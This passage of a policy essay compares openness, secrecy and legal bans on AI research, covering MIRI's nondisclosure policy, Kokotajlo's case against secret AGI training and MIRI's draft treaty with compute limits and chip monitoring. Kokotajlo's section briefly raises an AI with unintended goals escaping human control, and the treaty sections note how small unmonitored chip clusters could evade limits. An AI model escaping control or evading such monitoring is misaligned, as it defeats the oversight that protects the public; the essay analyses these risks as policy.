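| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, since society can prepare but rivals may race harder |
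| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, since outsiders can judge the project and may trust it more |

Sharing methods also makes it less likely that one group will monopolise the benefits of AI, and preventing this was a stated reason for founding OpenAI. But if developers can become secretive whenever they like, their openness now does not guarantee that they will share later. Bostrom also doubts that openness would improve safety by making AI systems more varied. Developers who use the same published code may build systems with the same flaw. Kapoor and colleagues expect more variety because users will adapt open models. Both effects may occur, because adapted copies can behave differently in everyday use and still share a hidden fault from the original.

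MIRI went further than OpenAI by keeping its results inside the institute unless someone decided to release them. It announced this policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research" in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about AI, and an insight that did so might also have made AI easier to build.

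This rule avoids the weakness of review, because nobody has to recognise a dangerous result for it to stay private. But it also prevents outsiders from correcting or using the harmless results, which are probably the great majority. A small institute can bear that loss more easily than a whole field could. Keeping its results private also doesn't stop anyone else from making the same discovery.

### Secret from whom?

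Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought that openness about advanced AI would lead to a reckless race. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. Kokotajlo expects a company that builds one to keep it secret for months and use it to develop stronger systems. He guessed that companies were already announcing important new capabilities three to nine months after first having them.

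During that time a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy, and a tiny group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to believe. If the group was wrong, an AI with goals that nobody intended might escape human control before anyone outside knew it existed. Being right would give the group more power than anyone in history has had, which even well-meaning people might abuse.

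Kokotajlo points out that the wartime bomb project stayed hidden from the US Congress but not from Soviet spies. AI secrecy could likewise keep research from independent scientists and the public but not from well-funded rivals.

An obvious objection to Kokotajlo's disclosure proposals is that announcing new capabilities would make rivals race harder. He thinks rivals are already going almost as fast as they can. This is hard to check, and DeepSeek's quick response to o1 is some evidence against it. He accepts that disclosure has downsides and says he is not confident in his proposals.

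He suggests that companies announce their best internal test scores, publish their arguments for why the systems are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. The weights would stay secret so that terrorists could not use them. This is close to Bostrom's division, since the public would learn about capabilities, safety and decisions without getting the means to copy the system. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 was a small step in that direction, but it involved one evaluator rather than thousands.

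### Making publication illegal

Voluntary secrecy fails as soon as one capable group refuses to take part. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want the law to restrict research so that no group can opt out. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, gives their argument for the restrictions.

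Governments could prevent superintelligence today by watching large data centres, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If home computers were ever enough, governments would have to monitor everyone's machines, and would probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the algorithm in a single 2017 paper made it practical to train useful language models on commercial chips. They want to make it illegal to publish the next such algorithm.

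They concede that no law can stop people from thinking about algorithms in private or sharing them through underground networks. They guess a ban would still deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations" and end most academic funding.

History gives some support to the assumption about corporations. American software companies generally obeyed the export rules on encryption, while Phil Zimmermann gave his program away. The figure for individuals is less reassuring than it sounds, because MIRI puts attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, and 0.1 per cent of that is 70 people, any one of whom could publish an existing secret. But a ban would also reduce the number of secrets, because research needs salaries, colleagues and computers, and most people would stop doing it. It would be better at slowing discoveries than at containing them.

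### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, turns this argument into a draft agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join. The agreement would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
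|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Inspectors approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models but not train new ones at that scale.

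To enforce the limits, governments would move every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored buildings. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an unmonitored group of 16 would reach 10²² operations in a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

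- much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI
- methods for training across scattered computers, or for evading the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which of this research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to prevent the forbidden research, and could not support or share it, including by teaching or publishing. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain unrestricted.

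Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think the training limits would soon fail without it. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today will need only 10²² once the compute required has fallen a hundredfold. That would take about 4.2 years at the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, or two years at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate. Anyone could then train an equally capable model without approval, on unmonitored chips.

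A sudden breakthrough would be worse, because it would leave no time to lower the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a much larger gain for large training runs, but found that such gains shrink in small ones. The first finding strengthens the case for restricting research, while the second makes superintelligence on home computers look less likely.

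The transformer has been public since 2017, and the draft does not try to suppress it. Scher and colleagues instead treat past publication as a reason to act sooner. Every published improvement permanently lowers the amount of compute that inspectors have to look for, and a government can keep only unpublished improvements from the public. The 2017 paper's publication cannot be reversed, but this does not show that publishing the next paper would make no difference.

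### Could anyone enforce it?

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the research ban relies on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials from the United States and China could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive protection and possibly money. A related treaty draft, *Article IX* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also let officials monitor researchers' whereabouts.

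The training limits would help expose forbidden research. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the rules. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed, especially if they were exploring a completely different approach to AI.

Several of the legal precedents in the draft are discouraging. The Restricted Data rule behind the *Progressive* case, secrecy orders on patents and export controls on cryptography did not keep civilian research secret for long. The centrifuge agreement of the early 1960s is a better comparison, because it restricted only new work and left the old papers alone, with some success. But the four governments involved were dealing with far fewer researchers, and with machines that took years to build. The International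 Science and Technology Center, another precedent in the draft, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A similar program might make AI researchers less likely to defy a ban.

Many people would object most strongly to the surveillance and to giving governments so much power over science. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could help authoritarian rulers but think the present course is more dangerous, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also argue that no government would accept a 10 per cent risk of human extinction from any other industry. This reply is very strong for readers who think superintelligence is possible soon and the risk is anywhere near 10 per cent. Others would see the agreement as doing certain and immediate harm to protect against a speculative danger.

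A ban could also make Kokotajlo's problem worse, because any government that broke it would have to work in complete secrecy. To detect cheating, the draft relies on whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and national intelligence services. As a last resort, it allows cyberattacks or military strikes on a project trying to build superintelligence, though such attacks would create dangers of their own.

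Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, others would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They say the political will for an agreement doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs. Willison reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That request is much weaker than a ban on publishing algorithms.

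### What each policy most depends on

Openness by default assumes that each release either adds little to the harm people can already do or helps defenders at least as much as attackers. This must remain true for as long as anyone keeps a copy, which is much harder to show than that a model is safe on the day it is released.

Review and staged release delay publication so that reviewers can learn what a result is for or defenders can prepare. Both policies depend on this happening before another group publishes. That is easiest to arrange for a known software flaw and hardest for a general method whose dangerous use doesn't exist yet.

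A developer that keeps its own work secret assumes that rivals will take long enough to catch up for the lead to be useful. A lead of a few months might be enough to fix a flaw or finish a safety test, but probably not to solve a basic problem in controlling advanced AI.

The legal ban assumes that some critical ingredient of superintelligence is still unpublished. If the existing methods are enough, restricting new ones comes too late, and the agreement has to rely entirely on controlling chips. The draft's notes raise a related worry. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI models were not obviously able to speed up AI research very much, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new models. By October 2026 METR had concluded that AI help was probably the main reason for faster progress at Anthropic. An agreement signed now might therefore also have to control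 what existing models do, and for models whose weights are already public, inspectors would have to find the computers that run them.
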